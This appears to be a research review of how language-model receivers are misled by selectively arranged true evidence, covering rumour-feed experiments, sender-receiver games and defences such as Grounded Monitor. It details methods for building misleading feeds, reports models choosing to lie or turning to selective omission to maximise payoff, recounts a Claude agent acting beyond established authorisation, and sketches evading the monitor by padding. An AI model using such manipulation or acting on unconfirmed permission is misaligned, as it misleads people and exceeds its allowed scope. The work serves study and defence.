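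Because sycophancy and openness are linked, there is also a limit to what an operator can gain by making a model resist suggestions. The best way to counter a selective sender is often to supply a fact the sender left out, such as the six failed tests, but a model that has learned to discount what people tell it may discount that fact too.

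## Experiments: misleading agents with arranged true reports

A group at the University of Liverpool built a test in which a sender can freely pick and arrange true facts to plant a particular belief, which none of the experiments on order, repetition and opinion allowed. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) first reported the test in January in *Lying with Truths*, and Hu and colleagues extended it in November with experiments on why it works.

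### Rumours that no post states

The test uses Twitter posts about six news events from 2014 and 2015: the Charlie Hebdo attack, the Sydney café siege, the Ferguson protests, the Ottawa shooting, the Germanwings crash and Vladimir Putin's disappearance from public view. The evidence pool held 4,950 items that an existing dataset labelled as true or as not rumours. The targets were 1,090 rumours that the same dataset labelled false or unverified.

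For each rumour, the sender was a team of AI agents running on GPT-4.1-mini. It chose items about the same event, rewrote them as short posts, put them in order and published them under several invented accounts. It could not use any item that stated the rumour. The Charlie Hebdo feeds averaged about seven posts.

The receiver was a language model acting as a neutral analyst. It read the feed without being told which rumour the sender had in mind, then reported what it took the main claim to be and its confidence. The researchers then showed it the rumour and asked for a verdict. Each model did this five times per rumour.

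One false rumour was that Ahmed Merabet, a police officer, was the first victim of the Charlie Hebdo attack. The attackers had already killed journalists inside the building. The sender's seven posts placed Merabet outside the building, mentioned a confrontation, noted the hashtag #JeSuisAhmed and confirmed his death. The receiver accepted the rumour in all five runs, citing the timeline. It had inferred from Merabet's place in the story that he was the first to die.

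An informed receiver could have used the logic of unravelling. A sender who wanted people to believe that Merabet died first would have shown a report saying so if one existed, so the absence of such a report counts against the rumour. The models could not easily reason this way, because they did not know that a single sender had arranged the feed.

Wording also helped the sender. In January, Hu and colleagues described posts that called Merabet "the first to confront the attackers", which puts the word "first" next to his name.

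### How often the models accepted the rumours

Twelve of the fourteen models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. The eight proprietary models accepted 74.4% on average, and the six open-weight models accepted 70.3%. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five runs voted or another model reviewed their reports.

| Models, from smaller or older to larger or newer | Rumours accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | 83.1%, 77.4% |
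| GPT-4.1 nano, mini, full | 85.5%, 72.7%, 65.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 91.5%, 76.7%, 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, 7B, 14B | 55.4%, 67.1%, 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 1.5B, 7B, 14B | 71.6%, 79.2%, 76.8% |

Among the OpenAI and Anthropic models, the larger or newer ones accepted fewer rumours, but among the Qwen models, the larger ones accepted more. Very small models may fail to make the connection that misleads larger ones, though the experiment did not test this.

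The fourteen-model test had no comparison condition, but Hu and colleagues later included one in a test of three small open models. They asked these models to judge 158 of the rumours from the evidence provided. With no posts, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B answered "true" in 0.4%, 0% and 5.5% of cases. With the arranged posts, they did so in 57.2%, 60.3% and 89.0% of cases. The posts therefore caused nearly all of the acceptance, but the comparison doesn't show how many rumours the models would have accepted after reading ordinary posts.

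A feed's success depended heavily on the particular story. When the researchers replaced the real names in the evidence with invented ones and had the sender write new feeds, acceptance fell to 36.9%, 37.3% and 64.1%. Swapping only the names in an existing feed moved acceptance by less than three points, so the drop came mainly from the new text rather than from the models no longer recognising the events.

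In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, the model reported confidence of 0.8 or more in its own summary of the feed and then accepted the rumour in at least half of all runs. It reported that confidence before seeing the rumour, so the figure doesn't directly measure how sure it was of the rumour.

The published percentages also suggest that the test used fewer than 1,090 rumours. The dataset lists 126 rumours about Putin's disappearance, which would give 630 verdicts per model over five runs. Yet ten of the fourteen acceptance rates for that event are multiples of 1/30, such as 16.7% and 63.3%, which is the pattern that five runs on six rumours would produce. The other four rates fit slightly fewer than 30 verdicts. The same arithmetic for all six events gives a total of 158 rumours, which matches the number of distinct rumours in the later tests. The overall rates are still based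 on a fair number of cases, but the rates for Putin's disappearance appear to be based on six rumours and those for the Germanwings crash on eleven.

### Removing and moving the strongest post

Hu and colleagues tested which posts mattered using 223 feeds that had fooled another model, covering 37 rumours in all. They had six small open models read each post alone and identified the post that most raised each model's belief in the rumour. They then removed that post from the full feed and compared the effect with that of removing a different post at random.

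Removing the strongest post changed the verdict from true to false in 15.5% of feeds on average, compared with 4.8% for a random post. These percentages include the roughly 40% of feeds that a model had not believed to begin with. Among the feeds that the models had believed, the figures are about 26% and 8%. A single post can therefore be decisive, but about three-quarters of the successful feeds still worked without their strongest post.

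The effect varied widely by model. Removing the strongest post instead of a random one lowered the odds of a "true" answer by 8% in the smallest DeepSeek model and by a factor of more than 2,000 in the largest Qwen model.

The researchers also inserted the strongest posts into 349 feeds of ordinary reporting about the same events. The odds of a "true" answer were about 8% higher on average, which is compatible with no effect. One model became detectably more likely to answer "true", another became detectably less likely, and the other four showed no clear change.

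This would not happen with independent pieces of evidence, such as the ten test results. A post that places Merabet outside the building suggests that he died first only when it is combined with posts about the start of the attack and his death.

However, the transplant test may understate how well a misleading post works when moved to another feed. The ordinary feeds covered 251 claims, while the inserted posts came from feeds about only 37 rumours. In many cases, the model may have been judging a claim that the post was not chosen to support.

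### Stories in invented worlds

If removing a post changes the verdict, the post influenced it, but removing a decisive piece of valid evidence would also change the verdict. Hu and colleagues therefore created 134 artificial worlds in which a program could check what the facts established. Each world contained entities linked by a relation such as "happened before" or "is inside". For example, if A happened before B and B before C, then A must have happened before C. But if the only known facts are that A and C both happened after B, the order of A and C is undetermined.

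The researchers measured how widely the effects of individual posts varied within a feed. In the Twitter data, this spread had seemed a possible sign of manipulation. A misleading feed had a larger spread than an ordinary one 72% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The table gives the same measure for the invented worlds. The first two rows cover eight models and the last row covers three.

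| Comparison text | How often the misleading narrative had the larger spread |
|---|---|
| Short statements of randomly chosen relevant facts | 90–100% |
| Narratives built from randomly chosen relevant facts, promoting an unsupported claim | 42–55% |
| Narratives whose facts established the claim | 28–51% |

A large spread therefore indicated narrative writing, whether or not the narrative was misleading. A detector that flagged feeds with an unusually large spread, compared with the short statements, would have flagged 81–100% of the valid narratives. The models correctly accepted the conclusions of those narratives in at least 96% of cases.

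Selection alone changed the pattern much less than storytelling did. When the facts appeared as short statements, those chosen to suit the claim produced a larger spread than randomly chosen ones in only 52–62% of comparisons. A sender may therefore not need to find the ideal facts if it can write a suggestive story around the relevant ones it already has.

The Charlie Hebdo feeds also suggest that composition matters. The full procedure achieved 77.0% acceptance, and leaving out the stage that split and ordered the posts lowered this to 69.7%. When one agent did everything from a single prompt, with the same pool of evidence, acceptance was 26.8%. These versions also used different amounts of computation, so the gaps do not measure the effect of order or of writing alone.

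Selection may still matter. The spread of responses doesn't measure acceptance, and Hu and colleagues give acceptance rates in the invented worlds only for the valid narratives. The posts in the narratives were also about five times as long as the short statements, so length may explain part of the difference. The "random" facts were all relevant to the claim, and the agents that turned them into narratives were still trying to make the claim plausible. We can learn little from the result about a sender who can hide strong evidence against a claim, as the manufacturer hides six failed tests.

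### How true the posts were

Some of the rumours may have been true, so a receiver that accepted an unverified rumour went beyond the posts but did not necessarily reach a false conclusion. In January, Hu and colleagues marked all six of their worked examples as untrue. In November, they said only that the dataset labelled the same six "rumour". One of these was that the Ottawa suspect was a convert to Islam. The sender's draft for that feed said that reports had mentioned a conversion, so accepting this rumour required much less inference than accepting the one about Merabet.

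There is also some doubt about the posts themselves. Items labelled "not a rumour" had not necessarily been confirmed. The sender then rewrote them, and the same model that did the rewriting, GPT-4.1-mini, checked the results against the originals. According to the January paper, the sender deliberately used ambiguity and generalisation. A vaguer version of a true report can lose the detail that would have prevented the false inference.

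The invented accounts also made one sender's posts look like independent reports from several people. The acceptance rates therefore measure the combined effect of selection, order, rewriting and the false appearance of independence.

The meaning of "acceptance" is also uncertain. In January, Hu and colleagues wrote that they had asked the receiver whether it believed the rumour, but in November they wrote that they had asked whether the feed supported it. These questions differ because a model might judge that the posts about Merabet support the rumour but don't settle it.

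### The same method with pictures

*VisualMontage* (Hu, Wei et al., 2026) tested the method on newer models, using images and better controls. It used claims about 61 videos of events such as rescues and launches. The source material showed each claim to be false. For each claim, the sender chose five to twelve items from a video, put them in order and added accurate captions to some. The table shows how often the models accepted the 544 claims in the evaluation.

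| What the model saw | Six proprietary models | Six open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Frames from across the video, in order | 7.6% | 9.0% |
| Frames from across the video, shuffled | 7.9% | 8.5% |
| Frames and captions arranged by the sender | 61.9% | 68.7% |

Newer models therefore have this weakness too. GPT-6 Sol accepted 62.3% of the false claims, Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted 63.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 48.6%, although the test did not include the strongest models of late 2026. A separate model checked the feeds for accuracy and for single items that revealed the claim, and passed 93% of them. Counting only acceptances based on feeds that passed lowers the averages to 56.9% and 63.3%.

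Shuffling ordinary frames made almost no difference, so a jumbled order is not enough to mislead these models. The sender's version changed both the selection and the order, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. The researchers illustrate the effect of order alone with two examples from launch recordings. In one, placing images of fire and smoke after the flight led the model to accept a false claim that it had rejected when the same frames were in their original order. In the other, the tactic failed, and the model accepted the claim in only two of five runs.

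Accurate captions seem to limit what a model reads into a picture. On 38 claims about aerospace recordings, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 72.1% when it saw only the images and 63.7% when it saw the feed with its captions. This is a small test of one model, but it suggests that a receiver may be safer with more information about each item, even if the sender chose all the items.

The high acceptance rates leave out the sender's failures. The evaluation covers 544 of the 620 claims the researchers prepared. In a separate test, feeds of six items fooled the receiver 65% of the time, but only 34% of all attempts to build such a feed produced one that passed the accuracy check and convinced the receiver in at least three of five runs.

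### Reasoning models

In January, Hu and colleagues concluded that "stronger reasoning capabilities increase susceptibility". Their main evidence was that the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, which are trained to reason, accepted more rumours than Qwen2.5 models of the same size. At 7 billion parameters, DeepSeek accepted 79.2% and Qwen 67.1%; at 14 billion, DeepSeek accepted 76.8% and Qwen 71.9%. Instructions to reason step by step also raised acceptance by a few percentage points in two models.

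In November, Hu and colleagues wrote only that step-by-step instructions had not prevented unsupported conclusions in those two models. They also corrected the January paper's baseline for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 77.0%, which was the larger model's rate, to 74.9%.

The November wording fits the evidence better. The models in the comparison are small, and their training may differ in other ways. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that a reasoning model was easier to mislead, but it tested only one such model and used fabricated evidence. In the experiments by Igoe and colleagues, writing out its reasoning made Qwen3 less sensitive to the order of the evidence. Reasoning could help a model notice a missing link or invent one, and these studies do not show which is more common in the strongest models.

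### From simulated feeds to real ones

All of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments with simulated accounts and users. The three papers on arranged true material come from the same group, and the January and November papers on text report the same acceptance test, so they do not independently confirm one another. As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, a real platform would also have ranking algorithms and people posting counter-narratives. For example, someone might reply to the posts about Merabet by pointing out who had died before him.

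The closest real incident that Hu and colleagues describe comes from a cybersecurity evaluation that Anthropic reported in September 2026. A Claude agent inferred that a real company was part of an authorised exercise, because the company's name resembled the fictional target's and the agent could reach its systems from the exercise network. Both observations were correct, but neither established that the agent had permission. The agent made the same kind of unsupported connection as the models that read about Merabet, although nobody had arranged the facts to mislead it.

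## Experiments: language models as senders and receivers

The models that read about Ahmed Merabet were not told that anyone had arranged the posts, and they faced no penalty for a wrong answer. In the economists' games, each side has some idea of what the other wants, and both earn scores that depend on what the receiver concludes. Several research groups have put language models into such games. Unlike experiments with fixed evidence, these games can show how senders change tactics when the rules change.

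### A seller, a buyer and a budget for checks

Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, built a game called MixTalk around three situations: a job application, a medical insurance claim and a used car for sale. The sender knows the true values of 12 or 24 attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 4. The receiver can check half of them. For a used car, the receiver can check how complete the service record is but not how reliable the car will be. Both sides know how the attributes tend to be correlated, so a complete service record raises the estimate of reliability.

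The sender claims values for as many attributes as it likes and adds a short statement in ordinary prose. Each claim has a cost, as gathering documents would. The receiver can pay for a limited number of checks, between two and eight depending on the game, and some of the checks are unreliable. It must then estimate every attribute, including those the sender left out.

The receiver's score is its accuracy minus a penalty for its checks. The sender's score rises when the receiver estimates some attributes accurately and others highly. The sender may lie, but it gets no reward for persuasion if a fully reliable check exposes a lie. MixTalk is therefore not limited to true statements, but it does measure what senders leave out and how receivers respond.

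Mahmud and colleagues scored the players on several measures, all weighted by the importance of each attribute:

- Omission is the share of attributes that the sender left out.
- Scepticism is the share of claims for which the receiver's estimate differed from the claimed value.
- Mistaken suspicion, which they call "paranoia", is the share of claims that were true but that the receiver did not accept.
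- Pessimism is how far the receiver's estimates of missing attributes fell below the average it would have expected before reading the message.

### Good senders and expensive receivers

Five models played both roles against one another. The table gives their average results in the games with 24 attributes.

| Model | Payoff as sender | Omission | Accuracy as receiver | Cost of checks | Payoff as receiver |
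|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.02 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill as a sender and skill as a receiver are "largely inverse". The first four models fit this pattern, since the two best senders were the two worst receivers. But GPT-4.1 mini, the only model that does not reason before answering, did badly in both roles. Five models are too few to establish a general rule.

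The receivers that did poorly were also not especially gullible, since all five models were about equally accurate. Nearly all the difference in their payoffs came from what they spent on checks. GPT-4.1 mini spent more than three times as much as Gemini 3 Flash and was slightly less accurate. The result may therefore reflect how well the models managed a budget more than how easily a sender could mislead them.

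GPT-4.1 mini also came closest to being a truthful but selective sender. Its false-claim scores rounded to 0.00 in both the small and large games, but it left out more than half of the attributes by weight. It earned 0.06 less than the best sender in the small games and 0.09 less in the large ones. Lying may have given the best sender some of that lead, but GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model, might also have chosen its omissions badly.

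Receivers rejected the sender's claims about half the time, often rightly. But about two-fifths of the claims GPT-5 mini rejected were true, compared with about one-seventh for GPT-4.1 mini, which checked far more. The measure is strict, because an estimate of 3 counts as rejecting a true claim of 4. An unreliable check could also have misled a receiver.

*Four Bridges* (2026) found a more dangerous form of mistaken suspicion in newer models. In this game, one agent knows which room is deadly and can warn the others, who cannot be sure that it is honest. In the 79 runs where the informed agent behaved honestly, Claude Opus 5 voiced doubt about the warning 84% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 65% of the time. Agents that voiced doubt entered the deadly room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for the rest. Doubt may not have caused the whole difference, since the agents were not randomly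 assigned to doubt or believe. The few agents already assigned to the deadly room were less likely to voice doubt than the others, so the agents were not simply resisting a plan that put them in danger.

### What receivers made of silence

MixTalk's pessimism score measures fairly directly whether language models treat silence about an attribute as bad news. Under full unravelling, a receiver would assume that a missing attribute is at the bottom of the scale, so it would mark down an attribute that averages 2 out of 4 by half the scale.

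The receivers showed little or no pessimism about missing attributes. In the small games, their average pessimism ranged from 0.03 to 0.10. In the large games, where every sender left out at least half of the attributes by weight, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini scored between −0.02 and 0.00, so on average they estimated missing attributes as if nobody had decided to leave them out.

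This looks like selection neglect, but the receivers had several reasons not to assume the worst. Each claim lowered the sender's payoff, so the sender might stay silent about a good attribute if disclosing it would gain it too little. For some attributes, the sender wanted the receiver to estimate the value accurately, so it had no motive to hide a low one. The receivers' instructions also told them to use the prior value for an attribute if they had no relevant information. A model that followed this instruction literally would score zero for pessimism even if it understood why the sender had stayed silent.

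Mahmud and colleagues found that the receivers marked down silence only a little, but could not calculate how much they should have, because the players can write anything they like and the game has no known solution. The product example from disclosure theory would give a clearer answer, because the right estimate for a product whose seller stays silent follows from the share of sellers who have proof. An experimenter could tell a model that share and check whether its estimates were correct.

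A receiver also has to notice that something is missing. MixTalk makes this easy, because the receiver has a list of all the attributes and must fill in each one. A brochure or a news report has no such list. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models were poor at detecting information removed from a text. They did worse when less was missing, and much better when a placeholder marked each gap. Current models may have improved, but the effect of placeholders suggests that MixTalk's receivers had an advantage that most readers of selected evidence lack.

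### When the receiver can check every disclosed fact

Mahmud and colleagues reran one pairing, with Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver, under two other sets of rules. In the "cheap talk" version, the sender faced no penalty for its claims and the receiver could not check any. In the "disclosure" version, the receiver learned the true value of every attribute the sender mentioned.

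Grok lied much more under cheap talk. Under disclosure, it largely stopped making false claims about checkable attributes and instead mentioned only the favourable ones. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a language model will turn to selective truth when lying stops working. Nobody had told it to do this, only to maximise its payoff.

GPT-5 mini was most accurate under disclosure, less accurate in ordinary MixTalk and least accurate under cheap talk, so omission did less damage than lying in this game. Some of the improvement under disclosure was automatic, because the rules gave the receiver the right answer for every attribute the sender named. The improvement doesn't show that GPT-5 mini drew the right conclusions about the attributes the sender left out.

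GPT-5 mini was less pessimistic about missing attributes under disclosure than under the other rules. Unravelling predicts the opposite, because a sender that cannot lie can hide bad news only by staying silent. GPT-5 mini seems to have become more suspicious in general when messages were less reliable, instead of becoming more suspicious of missing attributes under disclosure, where silence was most informative. The comparison used only one pair of models, so other receivers might behave differently.

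### Bayesian persuasion as a debating task

Cheng and You turned Bayesian persuasion into a task about opinions. A receiving model rates its support for a controversial claim from 1 to 7, a sending model argues for the claim, and the receiver rates it again. The sender's gain is the change in the rating. The evaluation used 475 claims from existing collections of arguments and online debates, with either one message or three.

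Stronger senders gained more, especially over several rounds. With Llama 3.1 8B as the receiver, DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 with three. GPT-4o gained 0.06 and 0.62, and Qwen2.5 7B gained only 0.02 and 0.23.

The choice of receiver mattered at least as much. DeepSeek-R1's single message moved Mistral 7B by 1.48 points, over six times as far as it moved Llama. Even an untrained model with three billion parameters moved Mistral by 1.34 points in three rounds, more than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama. A small shift after one message did not guarantee a small shift after three. Llama moved less than Qwen after one message (0.23 points against 0.71) but more after three (1.27 against 1.06). All these models are now old, and the receivers were small.

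These gains do not measure how persuasive selected true evidence is, because the senders could make false statements. Their instructions were to persuade by designing the flow of information and did not forbid falsehoods, and nobody checked the facts in their messages. In one sample conversation, DeepSeek-R1 cited precise sentencing statistics without giving a source that the receiver could check. The receiver's instructions also described the sender as someone who "still uses the information objectively", which could have made the receivers easier to persuade.

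The claims also had no agreed right answer, so a large change of opinion wasn't necessarily a mistake. Forty-five people reviewed conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama and judged that Llama had changed its view in a reasonable direction 77–85% of the time, depending on the round. This supports using Llama as a stand-in for a plausible listener, but it cannot show whether the listener ended up closer to the truth.

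Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, had a related problem putting classic persuasion games into words. In the mathematical version of the prosecutor example, a test that poorly distinguishes guilt from innocence can incriminate an innocent defendant, and the report of that result is still accurate. Li and colleagues replaced the investigation with a prosecutor who presents evidence, and counted describing an innocent defendant as guilty as a lie. Their senders learned when to lie as well as when to withhold.

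The experiments also tested receivers separately by fixing the sender's behaviour. The sender revealed either everything or nothing, and over repeated rounds of adjustment the receivers learned the best response in all three games. These are the two easiest cases, since the receiver only has to believe every message or ignore them all. A sender that is truthful but selective falls between these two cases.

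### A sender that describes its own rule

An informed receiver needs to know how the sender chooses what to say, and the sender can offer to explain this. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested persuaders that stated the odds of their own honesty. A car seller might say that if the car were bad, they would have an 80% chance of lying about it and a 20% chance of admitting it. A buyer who first thought the car had a 50% chance of being good, and who believed the seller's odds, should move to 56% on hearing that the car is good. But a seller who always lies about bad cars could state the same odds, and then the buyer should stay at 50%.

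When DeepSeek-V3.1 stated such odds and worked through the calculation, receivers accepted its proposal 98% of the time on average, compared with 58% when it made an ordinary appeal. In these tests, the persuader was given a full set of probabilities and payoffs. When it had to infer them from the story, receivers accepted 84% of its ordinary appeals, 87% of its proposals with the calculation, and 96% when it made the same case in everyday language without a calculation.

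Receivers whose instructions explained Bayesian persuasion were warier of ordinary appeals, accepting them 42% of the time, compared with 73% for receivers without the explanation. They were no warier of stated odds, which they accepted 99% of the time, compared with 97%. Knowing the theory seems to have led them to treat an unsupported promise as the binding commitment that the theory requires. He and colleagues did not measure how often accepting was the right decision, so some of these acceptances may have been sensible.

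A lack of mathematical ability probably does not explain the problem. Lin and colleagues gave several models standard persuasion problems with known solutions, and o3 and DeepSeek-R1 solved them reliably. But solving a game from a complete description does not require the receiver to ask whether the description is true.

### Genuine evidence, one part at a time

One set of experiments restricted the sender to genuine evidence. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* used transcripts from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The researchers divided each trial's evidence into three equal parts and showed them to a model one after another, either starting with the evidence most favourable to conviction or presenting the same items in reverse order.

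After reading only the first part, GPT-5 convicted 87% of the time when it had seen the prosecution's best evidence and 22% when it had seen the defence's. Claude Sonnet 4 convicted 87% and 45% of the time. These models had instructions to follow Bayes' rule. Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest gap, at 47% and 31%.

The models had read different evidence at this stage, so a gap is not in itself a mistake. But a judge who knew that the prosecution had put its best evidence first would expect the rest to be weaker and would convict less readily. The models saw no labels for the strength of each item, and a fixed rule set the order, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have allowed for this if they had known the sender was partisan. It does show how much a sender could gain by controlling what a model reads before it decides.

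The researchers also report that the order of the evidence affected the models' verdicts, even when the models were told to follow Bayes' rule. They base this partly on a sharp fall in convictions when weak evidence followed strong evidence. That fall alone proves little, since a perfect reasoner's confidence would also fall if the later items pointed towards innocence. The proper test is whether different orders of the same evidence still lead to different verdicts once the model has read all of it.

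### What the payoffs leave out

The scoring in these games shapes the behaviour they measure. In MixTalk, a receiver that catches a single lie with a reliable check gets full marks for accuracy on every attribute, although an insurer that caught a false date on a form would still not know how ill the patient was. This scoring rewards looking for one false claim over working out what the sender has left out.

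The players also know far more about each other than they usually would. MixTalk's receiver can see which attributes the sender wants to inflate and how much each matters to the sender. An agent screening job applications can guess that applicants want to look good, but it may not know which weaknesses they most want to hide. Each game is also separate from the others, so a sender has no reputation to protect and a receiver cannot learn from past dealings which senders leave things out.

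Finally, the game scores outcomes only for the sender and the receiver. If a receiver wrongly doubts a true insurance claim, its accuracy score falls slightly, but a real patient might go without treatment. A receiver trained only on such scores could learn to be too suspicious, because the scores would barely reflect the harm to people it wrongly turned away.

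## Defences and how they have tested

A useful defence makes a receiver less likely to accept misleading claims without making it reject sound ones. Most tests measured only the first effect, and several had no sender trying to persuade the receiver.

### More reasoning and more reviewers

The easiest defence is to make the receiver reason for longer. Hu and colleagues tested this on their Charlie Hebdo feeds by telling two small models to reason step by step before giving a verdict. Acceptance of the rumours rose from 67.8% to 70.9% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 74.9% to 81.7% in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may use the extra reasoning to elaborate a story it already treats as plausible.

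They also tested two kinds of review. In the first, five runs of the same model voted, and a rumour was accepted if at least three runs accepted it. In the second, a judge model read the feed and the five runs' reports, including their reasoning and confidence, and gave a final verdict. Depending on the model family, the acceptance rate was 59.6–75.0% with the vote and 57.7–69.5% with the judge. The average for single runs was about 65–77%, depending on the family, so neither kind of review removed many errors.

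Voting works when most voters are right and they make different mistakes. If each of five runs had an independent 70% chance of accepting a rumour, the majority would accept it 84% of the time, which is worse than a single run. In the experiment the vote changed little, which suggests that the runs, which had all read the same posts, mostly agreed about each rumour.

The judge was also a weak model, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek, which had accepted most of the rumours in the main test. A stronger judge might notice that the posts don't include who died first, but no judge could find six failed tests in a file that contains only the four passes.

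### Checking whether the posts support the claim

Hu and colleagues built a program, Grounded Monitor, that looks for claims that are promoted but not established. GPT-4.1-mini labels each post by whether it establishes the claim by itself, merely suggests it, counts against it, or has no bearing on it. For the claim "the airport has closed", a post about stranded passengers suggests the claim, while a post quoting the official closure notice establishes it.

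The monitor then scores how strongly the feed promotes the claim:

score = (establishing posts + suggestive posts − opposing posts) / (half the number of posts, rounded up)

The score cannot go below 0 or above 1. The alarm sounds if the score is at least 0.5 and no single post establishes the claim. In a feed of seven posts, two suggestive posts are enough. The receiver still sees the whole feed, along with a warning that the posts are consistent with the claim but do not establish it.

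The monitor flagged 91.1% of the 158 misleading feeds and 4.4% of 158 ordinary ones. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the ordinary feeds were random posts about the same event, in chronological order. Most of those posts had nothing to do with the rumour, so the monitor had little to flag.

True claims that someone is promoting are a harder test. Hu and colleagues made 80 such feeds with the procedure they used for the rumours, and these promoted their claims about as strongly as the misleading feeds did. The monitor found a post that established the claim in only 38.8% of them. Hu and colleagues do not report how often the alarm sounded, but the average score of 0.889 implies that it sounded for at least 40% of these true claims, and it could have sounded for up to 61%. The upper end is more likely, because the alarm sounded for nearly all the misleading feeds that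 had no establishing post.

Some of those alarms may have been correct. The procedure was designed to suggest a claim without stating it as fact, so many of the feeds may not have established their true claims. If so, a model that answered "uncertain" reasoned well but was scored as wrong. In ordinary reporting, a true claim is more likely to have a post that states it directly.

The monitor raised four small models' accuracy on 158 rumours and 80 true claims by 11.2–29.0 points when the feeds used real names and by 5.6–13.7 points when they used invented ones. However, a receiver that rejected every claim would score 66.4%. With the monitor, the models scored 68.3–76.8% on feeds with invented names, only 2 to 10 points better, and all four scored below 66.4% on feeds with real names.

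The comparison also changed the answer options along with the monitor. Models with the monitor could answer "uncertain", and the warning included instructions for when to do so, while models without it had to choose between "true" and "false". No group had the extra option without the warning, so the results don't show how much the monitor itself contributed.

A sender who knew the rule could try to evade it by padding the feed with other posts. Four suggestive posts get the maximum score in a feed of seven but 0.44 in a feed of eighteen, which is too low to trigger the alarm. The padding might make the feed less persuasive, since acceptance fell in the longest feeds Hu and colleagues tried. They did not test a sender who adapted to the monitor.

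The monitor judges posts one at a time, so it cannot recognise a conclusion that several posts establish together. For example, no single test result establishes that a product is good, so the monitor would raise an alarm as readily for a product that passed all four of its tests as for one that passed four out of ten.

### Checking facts on a budget

Another approach is to verify what the sender says. Checking takes money and time, so Mahmud and colleagues looked for a way to help receivers spend less on it in MixTalk, their game between a sender and a receiver. They used records of earlier games to find the receiver that had done best against each sender, and calculated how often these receivers checked each kind of claim in those games and how much they spent in total. They put these figures in the prompt of Grok 4.1 Fast, with a spending limit 25% above the average.

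With the guidance, Grok's payoff as receiver rose by 6.5% and its spending on checks fell by 18.7% in the games with 24 attributes. In the games with 12 attributes, its payoff rose by 0.8% and its spending fell by 3.1%. Mahmud and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the lower spending and report no loss of accuracy. But on their published averages, the lower spending in the larger games should alone have raised the payoff by about 0.05, and it rose by only about 0.03, so accuracy may have slipped slightly. There is no sign that the guidance made Grok better at working out what senders had left out.

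The test reused the senders' original messages, but a sender that learned which claims Grok now checked could have exaggerated other claims instead. Better checking also changes what senders do. When Grok was the sender, it switched from lying to omission once the receiver could verify everything it disclosed.

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested a defence against fabricated evidence rather than selected true evidence. Models looked for security flaws in computer code with the help of notes, some of which contained the false claim that a safety check was present. In the defence, the model verified each note in a separate step and was then shown which notes the code contradicted. This raised one model's accuracy on flawed code from 54% to 66%. A second model gained half as much, and its gain was not statistically significant. The defence doubled the number of calls to the model,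 and the verification step, examined by itself, wrongly refuted 45% of the true warnings.

Separate checking helped there because some notes were false. If a buyer's assistant checked the manufacturer's four passes, it would confirm all of them, and the buyer might trust the conclusion more.

Liu and Gao's study also gives reason for caution about defences that rely only on a better prompt. Their best instruction told the model to treat the notes as claims still to be verified. It raised accuracy by 18 points on the code they used to choose it, but on new code the gain was about 8 points and not statistically significant.

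### Training better judgement

Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3 with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. The penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. The correct probability always gets the lowest average penalty. For example, if a product has a 31% chance of being good, an answer of 31% gets an average penalty of 0.21, while an answer of 83.5% gets 0.49.

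On the biological hypotheses, neither Claude Opus 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol scored significantly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. The best trained model scored 0.177 (lower is better). Training also improved how models combined opposing results, which matters in a debate. Qwen3's large error on matched pairs of results, one for a hypothesis and one against it, fell below 1 deciban in two of the trained versions.

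The improvement carried over only partly to new subjects. A model trained on two of the three areas of biology kept between 26% and 70% of the full improvement when tested on the third. It still gave probabilities on roughly the right scale but was worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

No sender chose the evidence in this training, and Igoe and colleagues did not test the trained models on evidence that a sender had chosen. The training seems likely to give only limited protection against such evidence. A buyer trained on randomly chosen test results would learn that each pass multiplies the odds by 1.5, which is correct for random results. If the manufacturer then showed its four passes, the buyer would answer 83.5%, as a naive receiver would. To learn the right answer of 60%, the buyer would need training examples in which manufacturers had picked the results, and it would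 learn the correction only for the selection rules in those examples.

*Loyal Agents* (2026) comes closer to such training. It describes agents trained to protect the person or company they act for when an adversary supplies some of the information. In one set of tasks, the trained agents rarely adopted the adversary's claims. Their main mistake was drawing a conclusion that the authorised evidence did not support, even though they had read that evidence correctly. A check that the agents had reported their evidence faithfully would have missed this error. Hu and colleagues' feeds produced the same kind of error.

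### Keeping track of sources

A receiver that knows which reports repeat earlier ones can avoid counting the same evidence twice. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to use this information. The prompts stated which report came from which, and the training compared different versions of the same case. It penalised a model for changing its answer when the only new reports were repeats, and for letting a series of repeats change the effect of a later new observation.

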